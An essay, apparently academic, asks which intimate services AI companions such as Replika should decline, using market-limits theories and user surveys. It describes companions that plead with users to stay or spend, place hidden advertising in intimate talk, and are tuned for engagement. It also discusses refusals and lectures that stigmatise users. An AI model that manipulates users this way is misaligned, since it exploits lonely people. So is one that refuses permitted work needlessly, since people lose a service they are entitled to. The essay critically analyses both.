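# Which intimate services AI companions should decline, judged by theories of what should not be for sale

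## What AI companions sell and what it means to call something not for sale

An AI companion is a conversational AI system designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, such as that of a friend, partner or confidant. Apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi specialise in this, and many people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT the same way. The provider is the company that runs the system, sets its behaviour and collects the revenue.

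Providers of AI companions sell conversation, affection, erotic role-play and the feeling of being known. Until recently people got these things from each other, mostly without paying. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades over which goods people should not buy and sell, and their usual cases are prostitution, surrogacy, organs and votes. Companions are a newer case, and an unusual one because software provides the service. Which intimate services a companion should decline depends on what providers sell and on what "not for sale" means.

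Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, define companions more narrowly, as products marketed for friendship, romance and wellbeing. They exclude general-purpose chatbots because the companies behind them have different financial incentives. Those incentives do differ, but this definition would miss the many people who use general-purpose chatbots for companionship.

Muldoon and Parke find that the specialist products express empathy, have human-like traits such as a name and a backstory, and adapt to the individual user. Replika's maker advertises "the AI companion who cares", and Nomi's offers one "with Memory and a Soul". Simulated intimacy here means words and behaviour that present the system as loving, desiring, missing or needing the user. "Simulated" describes only the system's side, since people can know that they are typing to software and still feel comforted or hurt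 by it. Muldoon and Parke describe this with the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief", an automatic response that conflicts with what a person consciously believes.

### How many people use one

Estimates of how many people use AI companions vary with the question asked. The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at most about a fifth of the companion users could have lacked one. Companion users reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. In most countries, users most often gave the relationship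 a middling rating, though almost half of the Australian users rated theirs highly, compared with 12% of the Polish users.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives the latest figure for American adults, classing 27% of internet users as AI companion users. Its definition is broad and includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months. Within that group, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, so about one adult internet user in forty had used it romantically. A further question found that 31% of the group considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% called the relationship more complicated than that. Few used a specialist app. In the preceding six months, 83% had used ChatGPT for any purpose and 8% had used Character.AI. In the report's methodology, Rainie and Husser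 (2026) give a sample of 1,000 companion users from online panels and a margin of error of 3.68 points, which makes the smaller percentages imprecise.

Reported use is higher among teenagers. MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says* describes a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in April and May 2025. The survey found that 72% had tried a companion and over half used one at least a few times a month. These results and Gallup's one-third figure do not show a trend because the two surveys covered different ages and countries and worded their questions differently.

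### Where the money comes from

Few providers publish accounts for a companion product, but the Chinese AI developer MiniMax broke down its companion app's revenue by source in the document for its Hong Kong stock listing. The app is called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China.

| Talkie/Xingye revenue | Nine months to September 2024 | Nine months to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $9.9m (73%) | $11.2m (60%) |
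| Subscriptions | $2.9m (22%) | $6.6m (35%) |
| In-app top-ups | $0.7m (5%) | $1.0m (5%) |
| Total | $13.5m | $18.8m |

In the 2025 period the app averaged about 20 million monthly users, and 1.39 million users paid at least once, spending a little over five dollars each across the nine months. Top-ups buy credits, which users spend on virtual items. In companion apps these tend to be things like gifts or outfits for the character. MiniMax could earn from users who paid nothing only through advertisements. It records that revenue when a user views or clicks on an advertisement, and a user who stays longer can see more of them.

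MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports $42.6 million in revenue from all its consumer products, about double the year before. This figure is less helpful than those in earlier accounts because it includes revenue from a popular video generator.

Subscribers mostly pay for more of the companion. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) lists enhanced memory, unlimited messages and sexual content among the paid features of apps such as Replika and Kindroid. Character.AI subscribers pay for memory, faster responses, newer models and chats without advertisements. The paper concludes that these companies sell continuity, meaning that users pay to keep a relationship they already have, which seems right for the subscription apps. It also argues that selling users' behavioural data into advertising markets is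 not the main way companion companies make money. Talkie complicates that claim because advertising was its largest source of revenue, but MiniMax's figures show only that the app ran advertisements, not whether anyone used private conversations to target them.

Users give providers information as well as money. *The AI-mediated intimacy economy* (Bozdağ, 2025) describes a market in which people exchange personal and emotional data for experiences that cater to their needs. Providers use some of this data to refine their models. Muldoon and Parke, citing a Mozilla Foundation review of eleven romantic chatbots, report that over 90% of them sold user data to third parties. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, and 31% had a lot of or complete trust that their conversations were private.

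### Three parties, and nobody selling her own affection

A companion service therefore involves a user, who provides money, attention or data; a system, which produces the words; and a provider, which takes the revenue and decides what the system may do. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center wrote that AI does not care about its users but is good at making them feel that it does, and added, "That's what it is paid to do." This is nearly right, except that the payment goes to the provider. The system does not need an income and, as far as anyone can show, has no affection to sell.

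Much of the older literature on what should not be for sale is about the seller. Critics of markets in sex or surrogacy worry about the woman who sells because she is poor, and about what the work does to her. Those worries don't apply to AI companions, because no human being is selling her own affection. Concerns remain about the buyer, the people around the buyer, and how the trade affects everyone else's views of love or sex. The philosopher Debra Satz's test for a noxious market therefore still applies, since it considers weak agency, vulnerability, and harm to individuals and to society. Imitating a real person is the one service that still involves a human being on the supply side, usually without that person's agreement.

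The provider also has an unusual power to change a companion's character overnight. An agency cannot do this to a paid human companion, though she may quit. Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, and OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, a model to which many ChatGPT users had grown attached. Eom and colleagues note that in both cases, users who had built intimate habits around the old behaviour grieved the change.

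### Eight services

"Companionship" is too coarse a word to judge. Providers offer, or could offer, at least eight separate things under it:

1. Everyday warmth and listening. The user talks about the day and the system answers with interest and sympathy.
2. Professions of love, including statements that the character has missed the user or needs them.
3. Sexual role-play between adult characters.
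4. Role-play of sexual violence, humiliation or childlike characters.
5. Imitation of a real person, who might be a celebrity, a former partner or a dead parent.
6. Emotional appeals to stay or spend, as when a user types goodnight and the character replies that it will be lonely.
7. Advertising inside intimate talk. A user describes a month of insomnia, and the character recommends a brand of sleeping tablet.
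8. Charging for the companion's memory and personality to continue, so that a user who stops paying finds the same face with no record of the past year.

Emotional appeals, advertising and charges for continuity differ in kind from the other services. They make money from a bond that those services have already created, and hardly anyone would ask for them. Some users notice this, and in the Elon survey 27% said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking.

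### Two senses of commodification

Commodifying something, in the narrow sense, means buying and selling it. In the broad sense, it means treating the thing as if it had a price and could be exchanged for anything else of equal price, whether or not anyone pays for it.

Suppose Ana drives her friend Ben to the airport at five in the morning. If Ben gives her forty dollars for the ride, they have commodified it in the narrow sense. If Ben pays nothing but reckons that he has saved a forty-dollar taxi fare and now owes Ana a favour of about that size, he has commodified the ride in the broad sense. Most people would find this calculation colder than the payment, at least if the payment was for petrol. People can also pay for a service without commodifying it in the broad sense. For example, a patient may pay the same therapist for years and never consider replacing her with a cheaper one.

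Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the American legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin. Her 1987 article "Market-inalienability" is named after her term for goods that people may give away but should not sell. Bertrand (2018), in *Beyond Commodification*, introduces an interview with Radin by asking what happens when intimate parts of a person's life, such as sexuality or privacy, are for sale.

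A companion subscription is a sale, so it falls under the narrow sense. The broad sense raises a separate concern about how people come to see their friends. One respondent in the Elon survey would drop a current AI tool for a better one "with zero emotional response". That attitude is sensible toward a tool, but a person who came to think of friends that way would have commodified friendship without paying anything. If companions teach people to do that, abolishing the monthly fee would not help. The surveys provide little evidence on whether they do. In the Elon sample, 59% would rather have a conversation with friends and family and 11% with AI. That is mildly reassuring, but people can prefer friends and family and still treat them as commodities.

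### Three questions that run together

In arguments about AI companions, "not for sale" tends to cover three claims: that a service should not exist, that nobody should charge for it, and that the model should refuse to provide it when a user asks.

The law can forbid selling something while still allowing people to give it away. In most countries, a person may give a kidney to a relative but may not sell one. The rules for votes are stricter, since a citizen may neither sell a vote nor give it away. An argument that professions of love should not be sold therefore does not show, without further argument, that AI companions should never make them.

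A model can refuse to write a scene, but only the people who run the company can refuse a subscription tier or an advertisement that other software places beside the chat. Sometimes a model also has good reason to refuse a drunk and despairing user something that would be harmless on most other evenings. Refusals can also do harm. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term users, and the harms they recorded included safety mechanisms that stigmatised the people they were meant to protect. The same interviewees wanted neither prohibition nor deregulation.

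To "decline" a service means not providing it at all, either because the company leaves it out of the product or because the company's rules require the model to refuse it.

### The no-sale comparison

One way to separate objections to the sale from objections to the service is to imagine the same service without the profit. Suppose a free model runs on the user's own computer, with no subscription, no advertisements and nobody collecting the logs. If an objection still applies, it is not only to the sale. This is the no-sale comparison, and everyday listening is a good case to try it on.

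A man comes home from a bad shift and types out the story. The software asks what his supervisor said, remarks that it sounds exhausting, and asks whether he has eaten. If it is a commercial app, it is open to several complaints. Muldoon and Parke describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox" in which a provider can profit from prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve, because a dependent user brings in more revenue and data. The provider also holds a record of what he said about his supervisor, and it may alter or withdraw the character next month. None of these complaints applies if he runs the software on his own machine, where nobody profits from keeping him up late.

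Some complaints about the service itself remain. The software may agree with him too readily, as 35% of the companion users in the Elon survey said theirs did at times. He may call his sister less often. Nobody is listening to him, which might or might not bother him. These complaints deserve some weight, but they are about as serious as those one could make about a diary or late-night radio. Gallup also linked companion use to loneliness, but nobody knows which leads to which, so the link doesn't yet add to the complaints. So far, the comparison raises few serious objections to everyday listening, and most of what is wrong with the paid version lies in the terms of the sale.

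The comparison has limits. The free model may have been trained on the reactions of paying users, and it can keep flattering people after the business that rewarded flattery is gone. When an objection does disappear along with the sale, the comparison doesn't show whether the problem was the price itself or the incentives that came with it. That distinction hardly matters for listening, but it might matter a great deal for professions of love, since some people think that paying for such words spoils them even when the seller behaves impeccably.

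### Four verdicts

Each of the eight services can get one of four verdicts. The mildest is that providers may sell it on any terms that adults accept and ordinary consumer law permits. The next is that they may sell it under limits, which Radin calls incomplete commodification because rules protect the part of the good that is not commercial. For example, a provider might charge a flat fee for listening, so that it doesn't earn more when a lonely person spends more hours talking.

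A provider may also offer a service but never charge for it separately. An airline fare covers life jackets, for example, and passengers don't pay extra to use one in an emergency. This approach suits things that a buyer cannot reasonably bargain over once the service has begun, and a companion's memory of its user is an obvious candidate.

The last verdict is that the provider should decline to offer the service. Banning the service for everyone, or blaming the person who wanted it, would need further argument. Declining is the only verdict that leaves the user without the service. It is justified only if the objection still holds in the no-sale comparison, or if it can be shown that no workable limit on the sale would meet the objection.

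## The case for letting adults buy what they want

Declining a service leaves an adult without something they asked for, and whoever recommends declining owes that adult a reason. Suppose Ruth, a retired bus driver, pays fifteen dollars a month for a character that flirts with her in the evenings. She knows it is software. Her son finds it embarrassing. The argument for leaving her alone runs like this:

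1. Ruth is a competent adult who understands what she is buying and wants it.
2. The sale harms no human seller, because no human being is selling affection or sex.
3. What she does is private. It happens on her own phone and asks nothing of her neighbours.
4. A company that refuses her puts its own judgment about her life in place of hers.

Together, these premises create a presumption in favour of selling. Neither her son's embarrassment nor the thought that she could find something better to do rebuts it. Anyone who wants the provider to decline has to show that one of the premises is false or that something outweighs her choice.

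The premise about refusal is weaker than it looks, because a company is not a government and may stay out of a business it dislikes. A bookshop that stocks no erotica does not wrong its customers, and Ruth cannot insist that any particular provider flirt with her. But if a provider refuses her for her own good, she can fairly expect it to be right about what is good for her. Her complaint is stronger if only two or three companies run models worth talking to, or if a law makes all of them refuse.

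### What a person may do for free

In *Markets without Limits*, the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that whatever people may do for free, they may also do for money. They agree that there are many things nobody should sell, but they argue that the wrong doesn't come from charging money. Nobody should sell child pornography, because nobody should have it. A shop shouldn't sell a baseball bat to a man who announces that he will beat his girlfriend to death with it, and it shouldn't give him one either. Brennan and Jaworski reject the category Radin called market-inalienable, which covers things people may normally have and give away but should never sell.

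Brennan and Jaworski argue mostly by rebutting objections. On the website of GISME, a Georgetown University institute for the study of markets and ethics, they say they presume that voluntary, mutually beneficial trades are permissible and then look for a good reason to think otherwise. In *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, they reject the idea that a sale can be wrong because of what it communicates. Their reply to a critic, *If you can do it for free* (2021), puts the thesis more carefully: if people may give something away, some realistic way of structuring a market makes it permissible to sell, though many other ways of selling it may be wrong.

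Applying this to companions requires a free version to compare with the paid one, and that is hard to find. A friend might flirt with Ruth for free, but that is a different service, because the friend is a person and may mean it. A free account from the same provider doesn't qualify either, because the provider is still doing business with Ruth. MiniMax's companion app earned more from advertising than from subscriptions, and free users also supply data and may subscribe later.

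The nearest thing to a gift is a model running on her own computer, as the no-sale comparison imagines. Some people build these. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 discussion threads on the Chinese platform RedNote from the months when new national rules took effect and several large providers restricted or withdrew companions. One user with a local set-up found that it rarely sent messages unprompted and that making it feel familiar took work. Another user, advised to rebuild a companion locally, replied that they had no computer.

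With that rough baseline, the principle helps with some services. If Ruth may flirt with a program on her own laptop, there is some acceptable way for a company to charge her for it, and the same goes for listening and for sexual role-play between adult characters. The principle helps very little with professions of love, because people disagree about whether software should make them at all. Appeals to spend money have no free version to compare with, because without a price the character would have nothing to plead for.

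Advertising inside intimate talk resembles product placement in films, which Brennan and Jaworski discuss. If the makers of *Iron Man* may put Tony Stark in an Audi because they like Audis, they may also take money for it. By the same reasoning, an AI companion that may recommend a sleeping tablet may do so for a fee. But film audiences aren't asking for advice, whereas someone who has just described a month of insomnia more or less is. A hidden payment would mislead her about why the companion recommended the tablet. Brennan and Jaworski could condemn this without giving up their principle, since it is wrong to mislead someone who asks for help even when no money is involved.

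### Sexual liberty and privacy

In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that liberty includes the freedom to engage in certain intimate conduct. It left out public conduct, prostitution, and cases involving injury, coercion, minors or people who might find it hard to refuse. Harvard law professor Jeannie Suk Gersen asks in *Sex Lex Machina* (2019) how far this freedom would extend to sex with robots.

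Suk Gersen's answer depends on what sex with a robot counts as. If it is masturbation, the robot belongs with vibrators. If it is an intimate relationship, it looks more like what *Lawrence* protected, although the Court had in mind a bond with another person. If it is sexual contact with something that, like a child or an animal, cannot consent, it falls among the exceptions. Public opinion doesn't settle the matter. In a 2017 survey she cites, 33% of adults thought sex with a robot was more like masturbation, 14% considered it intercourse, and 27% thought it was neither.

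Suk Gersen is writing about life-size machines with silicone skin, whereas Ruth's companion is text on a phone, so the comparison with non-consent is strained. Characters in novels cannot consent either, and nobody thinks that reading erotica requires their consent.

American courts have disagreed over whether sexual privacy protects buying as well as private sexual conduct. After *Lawrence*, one federal appeals court upheld Alabama's ban on selling sex toys, citing public morality, while another struck down a similar ban in Texas. The Texas ruling is more convincing, because a freedom to use something in private means little if nobody may sell it.

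None of this obliges a company to sell. Constitutional rights limit governments, so they count against bans and only indirectly against a provider's refusal. Suk Gersen suggests that lawmakers might regulate the makers of sex robots rather than the users, though she expects free-speech objections, since programming how a robot talks is almost certainly expression. Ruth's evenings are private from her neighbours but not from the provider, which can keep every word. That is a good reason to restrict what the provider does with the transcripts, but not a good reason to refuse her.

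Sex may also be a smaller part of AI companionship than critics suppose. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion communities on Reddit, fewer than 8% of the posts about relationships centred on sexual role-play, while companionship and romance each accounted for roughly six times as many. Some of those forums prohibit explicit material, and people may not want to discuss their sex lives with strangers, so sexual role-play could make up a much larger share of private use.

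### People with few alternatives

A choice matters more to someone who has few others. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, say the people who might gain most from an artificial friend include those who are shy, wary after abuse or failed friendships, severely disfigured, or unable to leave the house. A housebound person can already make friends online but eventually has to explain why they never meet, which an AI companion doesn't require. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, whom Suk Gersen cites, similarly argues that robots might sexually satisfy severely disabled and elderly people.

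Critics concede much of this. The philosopher Jeanne Proust fears that companions will weaken people's ability to relate to each other, but in *Cyber-Intimacies* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, she grants that they might benefit elderly people and those with limited mobility, social anxiety or past trauma. She rightly adds that the companies' founders are not merely targeting marginalised groups. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a paper mostly about risks, makes a similar concession for places where mental health care is scarce or where people are ashamed to seek it.

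These cases are plausible but haven't been measured, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on companions' psychological and social effects mixed. Still, an adult who cannot leave the house shouldn't have to wait for the research to finish before having a companion to talk to. The argument supports offering her company, and perhaps sex, but not showing her advertisements, and customers like her are the easiest to overcharge because they have no alternative.

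Refusal can also add to stigma. The philosopher Neil McArthur regards "digisexuality", sexuality centred on technology, as a new identity and worries about the harm stigma does to people who have it, a concern Proust shares. For *Large Language Lovers* (2026), Lee, Bo and colleagues interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and studied a large Reddit forum. The communities objected even to the word "user", which they felt made their relationships sound less valid. One participant's husband had asked for the AI relationship to stop, while another's wife didn't mind and liked how happy it made him.

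Disapproval of unusual love lives has led to injustice. *Lawrence* began when Texas prosecuted two men for having sex with each other. A provider that answers a romantic message with a lecture on unhealthy attachment repeats some of that disapproval. But this objection applies to how a provider refuses at least as much as to whether it refuses, because a plain "This app doesn't do romance" doesn't insult the user.

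### Whether the friendship is worth having

Some philosophers defend Ruth's right to a companion and also argue that she may be getting something good from it. In a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher distinguishes friendships of utility, friendships of pleasure and Aristotelian friendships, in which people share values and make each other better. Critics say that a robot cannot be an Aristotelian friend because it has no inner life to share, presents itself dishonestly, is not the user's equal and can join in only a few kinds of activity.

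Danaher replies that nobody can inspect a human friend's inner life either. People judge their friends by how they behave, so a machine that behaved equally well would qualify as a friend. He also argues that most friendships fall short of Aristotle's ideal and are still worth having. A tennis partner could lie about his job and his family without spoiling the tennis. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), Danaher adds that robots can complement human friendships as well as fill some of the same roles.

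The tennis partner example is enough to defend Ruth's evenings. The reply about behaviour is harder to accept for a commercial product. Danaher asks how a robot that serves its manufacturer at the user's expense would differ from a human friend who betrays someone's trust. One difference is that a provider can build the betrayal into every copy and test which form of betrayal earns the most money.

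Munn and Weijers drop the Aristotelian standard. On their definition, friends need only have positive intentions toward each other and find a clear majority of their interactions rewarding. They don't require feelings, since a stoic friend may be more useful in a crisis than an emotional one. They think AI can meet this standard, because programmers can make the user's wellbeing a system's goal. They conclude that nobody has a duty to discourage these friendships, and that losing one would be a significant harm.

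Munn and Weijers use their definition to rule out the con artist who befriends someone in order to exploit them, however guilty he feels. A companion that its provider has tuned mainly to keep Ruth paying fails the definition for the same reason. They also treat continued payment as good evidence that a user finds the conversations rewarding. It often is, but a person who would lose a year of shared history by cancelling might keep paying for a companion she no longer enjoys.

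### Where refused users go

There is also the practical argument that if a careful provider turns Ruth away, she may go to a careless one. Many of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed thought OpenAI was inconsiderate of people with AI companions, and decided to move their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own machine. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about human-AI romance, found that some people unhappy with moderation left particular apps without giving up intimate chatbots. Several participants in Eom and colleagues' interviews also saw switching as a possible response to harm, especially if they could take their conversation history with them.

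So refusal moves some of the demand elsewhere. These studies don't show that it moves people to worse providers, and several of the chatbots on Lee and colleagues' list are not obviously worse than ChatGPT. The studies also draw heavily on people attached enough to post in a forum or sit for an interview, and these people are the most likely to follow a companion elsewhere. Even some of the committed users Yuan and colleagues studied uninstalled the app or said goodbye.

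The argument that buyers will otherwise go to a careless seller would justify too much by itself, since people selling almost anything can make it. It has weight when refusal predictably sends people somewhere worse and a careful provider would make the service safer. Adult role-play might meet both conditions, because a careful provider can check ages and protect the logs. Emotional appeals to stay or spend don't, because they consist entirely of pressure, which a careful provider can't make safer.

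### Limits that defenders of choice accept

Children are not competent adults, so the argument doesn't cover them, but keeping them out is difficult in practice. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, some users wanted sensible limits for the young and no sexual material, but thought that abrupt, total restrictions also took away emotional and creative uses. One user quit a platform that asked for a face scan, fearing exposure to hackers. Adults may have to pass the same checks and give up some privacy to protect children. Many would probably accept that. One Chinese user, as paraphrased by Yuan and colleagues, would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if established relationships could continue.

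Deception undermines consent, because Ruth has agreed only to what she thinks she is buying. Ruby Jean Hornsby's thesis on friendship with robots distinguishes users who have the delusion that a robot is their friend from users who are playing make-believe. People who favor choice can defend make-believe without defending a provider that encourages the delusion. It will sometimes be hard to tell the two apart, because some reactions to a companion are automatic.

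Manipulation is more troublesome, because a companion can influence the judgment that defenders of choice want everyone to respect. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview and diary study of young adults, notes that commercial interests could exploit people's strong desire for romance. Some posters in *Technically Love* complained of unrequested sexual advances and of characters that professed intense attachment after a short absence. Respecting users' autonomy does not require a provider to supply either. Eom and colleagues describe platforms that profit from emotional engagement and then hand responsibility for the harm back to the user, but the user's choice is a poor defence for a company that designed the pressure on that choice.

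The argument also doesn't justify harming third parties, because Ruth's privacy doesn't give her a right to other people's likenesses. Brennan and Jaworski condemn subscribing to a website of stolen intimate pictures, and they would condemn it just as much if the site were free. A companion that imitates a former girlfriend from her old messages without her consent is wrong for a similar reason. Less direct harm, such as users treating women worse, would also count if someone could show it.

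### Freedom as self-development

So far, Ruth has counted as free when nobody stops her. Radin (1987), in *Market-Inalienability*, calls this negative liberty and thinks it inadequate. People become who they are partly through their relationships and surroundings, so they need suitable surroundings to develop. If selling something would damage those surroundings, limiting its sale can be what Radin calls "freedom-enhancing".

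Ruth's grandson might grow up among people who learned romance from characters that never disagree, get bored or need anything awkward. Nobody would forbid him to look for a human partner, but he would meet fewer people who know how to be one. He would have lost a good deal of freedom on Radin's view, though none on the negative view. This is a serious reply because it could happen even if all the premises about Ruth's competence and privacy were true.

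It depends, though, on companions having that effect on a large scale, and Danaher thinks they might do the opposite. Radin asks why people shouldn't be able to choose both the market version of a thing and the non-market one, which she calls the liberal question, rather than simply assuming such effects. She answers that a ban can be justified when the two cannot coexist and the unsold version is morally better. She wants each good judged separately, and she points out that people value their homes in ways unrelated to money even though homes have a price.

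Liberals object less to Radin's caution than to letting someone else decide which attachments help a person develop. Radin accepts that this decision takes a moral judgment for which there is no formula, and that society may judge an attachment bad for people who sincerely identify with it. A liberal will answer that nobody should hold that power over Ruth. Majorities have been confidently wrong about love before, and in her case the judge might be a product team. Some of the Chinese users whom Yuan and colleagues studied similarly complained that a measure meant to protect them could undermine its purpose by taking away their choices. Radin also worries about elitism, since the people who gain from a ban may be comfortable enough to care about the general quality of life, while poorer people lose an option. Similarly, people with plenty of friends could end up deciding what companions may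 offer to people without any.

This answer is a good objection to refusing Ruth for her own good, but a weaker one to limits that protect the conditions for choosing, because liberals need those conditions too. Radin notes that even a narrow freedom to trade depends on a social environment that somebody has to maintain. Both sides can therefore agree to stop a provider from manipulating Ruth. They still disagree about a service that she understands and enjoys but that might make human love harder to find if enough people bought it. To justify declining such a service, a provider would need evidence of its effects on other people, not just a theory of how Ruth should spend her time.

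## The test for noxious markets: weak agency, vulnerability and harm

Debra Satz, a political philosopher at Stanford, judges a market by what it does to people, including those who never bought or sold in it. In *Noxious Markets*, Satz (2010) rejects the idea that some goods are too special to sell, and she thinks a market in credit or housing can be worse than a market in sex. She objects to noxious markets because they tend to leave people unable to deal with each other as equals. She would not condemn an AI companion merely for dealing in affection, but only if it did badly on at least one of four parameters.

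### Four parameters

Two of the parameters concern the source of a market, meaning the condition people are in when they enter it. Agency is weak when people know too little about what they are trading or its consequences, or when someone else trades on their behalf. Satz gives the example of surrogacy. A woman who has never been pregnant can hardly know what giving up the child will be like, and the long gap between signing and birth makes her feelings harder to predict. Vulnerability concerns bargaining position. A desperately poor man who sells something for far less than it is worth may be better off afterwards, but he has accepted an offer that nobody with a decent alternative would take.

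The other two parameters concern outcomes. A grain market does extreme harm to individuals if prices leave some people starving. Plenty of markets leave people worse off without being noxious, so Satz sets the threshold at what she calls basic interests, which are a minimum of wellbeing and enough agency to have some say in the decisions that affect one's life. A market does extreme harm to society when it damages the conditions people need to make claims on each other without begging or pushing each other around. Child labour does this, because children who work instead of going to school grow up less able to claim their rights or take part in public life.

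A high score on a single parameter can be enough to make a market noxious. Satz says weak agency can be troubling even without serious harm, and her examples include products aimed at young children and products based on deception.

Hidden advertising in a companion's conversation fits the deception example well. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) wants the law to ban undisclosed promotion in intimate chat, but he accepts that the economic damage will probably look trivial in any single case. On Satz's test he doesn't need to show a large loss, because the deception already counts against the sale if a user mistakes a paid recommendation for friendly concern.

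### Fitting the remedy to the problem

Satz reserves bans for noxious markets that undermine people's equal standing, such as those in which people sell their votes or sell themselves into slavery. In other noxious markets, if the problem is weak agency, the remedy may be better information. If it is vulnerability, governments can redistribute income or provide alternatives outside the market. A ban can be a mistake even when the objection to the market is justified. Satz (2023), in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*, points out that almost every country forbids kidney sales, yet a black market thrives.

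For a lonely person, an alternative might be a befriending scheme, a day centre, or a companion that a public library offers for free. A provider can't supply most of these, but it can let users take their conversation history to a competitor.

In Satz's account of the *Titanic*, passengers could buy tickets with or without a guaranteed place in a lifeboat. Even if every passenger had understood the risk and could have afforded first class, Satz would guarantee everyone a minimum of safety, because otherwise employers could make their staff travel on the cheap tickets, and in an emergency somebody would have to push those people out of the boats. The same reasoning counts against selling a cheaper companion that responds less carefully when a user mentions suicide.

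### When the buyer is the weaker party

Brouwer (2014), in *Discussing Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, tabulates the five markets that Satz examines in detail: surrogacy, prostitution, child labour, voluntary slavery and kidneys. He lists poverty as the vulnerability in all five, and the poor person supplies the labour or the organ. He reports that a black-market kidney costs about $200,000, of which the donor receives $5,000.

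With AI companions, the seller is a company and the buyer is more likely to be the vulnerable one. Satz's test still applies because she doesn't limit vulnerability to sellers. She also worries about urgently needed goods with few suppliers, and about trades in which one side needs the good much more than the other. A provider with a million subscribers loses little when one cancels, while that subscriber may have nobody else to talk to.

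Arnet (2025) objects that companions rely on loneliness to generate demand, but pharmacies rely on illness in the same way. A seller exploits a need by using it to get terms that a less needy buyer would refuse. The price of a companion is usually not such a term. Paying users of MiniMax's app, for example, spent very little on average. There are exceptions, such as the husband Figueroa mentions, whose virtual girlfriend cost him $10,000. But the worst terms often concern matters other than price, such as what the company may do with the transcripts or whether it can change the character without notice.

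A buyer can also become more vulnerable after the purchase. On the first day, a lonely person can choose among dozens of apps. A year later, only one company has the character whose stored memory includes her divorce, so for her a competitive market has become a monopoly.

DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, argue that the law misses this because it treats vulnerability as a fixed status that children have and most adults lack. They describe a man who starts drinking after a trauma and becomes attached to a chatbot. He belongs to no protected group, so no special safeguard applies. In their view, vulnerability comes in layers that depend on a person's situation, and a company can add layers by design.

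They use Replika's removal of erotic role-play as an example. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, worried about children, ordered the company to stop collecting Italian users' data. The company apparently responded by ending erotic conversation for everyone, and users reacted so badly that it posted suicide prevention information. It later restored the feature for users who had come to rely on it. The order was meant to protect children but ended up hurting these users, another vulnerable group, whom the regulator hadn't considered.

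Like Satz's surrogate, who can't foresee how attached she will become, someone who subscribes to an AI companion in January doesn't know how she will feel about it by December. A warning at sign-up might help a little, but Eom and colleagues found that long-term users who recognised the risks kept using their companions and managed the risks as best they could. They take this as a reason to doubt rules that depend on informing users. Their doubt seems right for users who want to stop and can't. But people also knowingly accept risks for things they value, as mountaineers do, and we can't tell from 20 interviews with committed users which description fits most subscribers.

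### The people behind the software

An AI companion can type "I love you" without any person feeling or faking affection, but people still work on these systems. Asia (2025), in *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, describes working as a "chat moderator" in Nairobi. He had trained to work in air cargo, found no job in it and was behind on his rent. The company paid him five cents a message to play three to five invented people at a time, and he sometimes took over conversations that a colleague had begun days earlier. He could not refuse or skip a conversation. A non-disclosure agreement kept him from telling his wife about the work, though she slept a few metres away while he told strangers that he loved them. Another chat moderator told him about a partner who had left and taken the moderator's two-year-old son with her.

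Asia came to suspect that the company was using his messages to train AI companions, or that some customers thought they had bought an AI companion and he was impersonating it. The company never told him whether he was right. His testimony is good evidence about paid human chat and much weaker evidence about how companies build AI companions. But if either suspicion is correct, the poor and vulnerable seller in Satz's cases is still part of this market, hidden from users.

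The evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is more direct. According to the OECD's *xAI Compels Employees to Surrender Biometric Data for Flirtatious AI Chatbot* (2025), xAI made employees sign over rights to their faces and voices to train a companion called Ani. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that the company also asked staff to sign a waiver accepting exposure to sexual, violent and disturbing material. Some workers told Business Insider they had come across AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

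These workers need the right to turn down particular tasks, proper pay, and contracts that let them talk to their families or a doctor. Dropping a service from the app might not spare them, because a company that blocks violent sexual material may still need people to look at some of it to train the filter.

In *AI, intimacy, and the end of love*, Gertz thinks that the usual question, whether a user's romance is real or good for them, draws attention away from harms to other people. He lists moderation work, data extraction, and the water and energy that data centres consume. A libertarian can say that users' enjoyment is nobody else's business, and Gertz answers that other people are harmed by it. He is right that those people count. But a chatbot that writes spreadsheets also needs data centres, so the environmental harm is no special reason to decline intimate services.

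### People close to the user

Satz considers everyone a transaction affects, including people outside it. Her example is the diamond trade, which has funded civil wars among people who never bought or sold a diamond. An AI companion may similarly affect the user's husband, daughter or old friend, who had no part in the purchase.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cites a randomised trial in which, for some groups, investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. Eom and colleagues likewise treat strain on a user's other relationships as a risk that falls partly on others. This is a real harm, but golf and long working hours also take people away from their families. A neglected spouse has a grievance but has not fallen below Satz's threshold of basic interests, though a spouse could fall below it if their partner secretly spent the family's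 savings.

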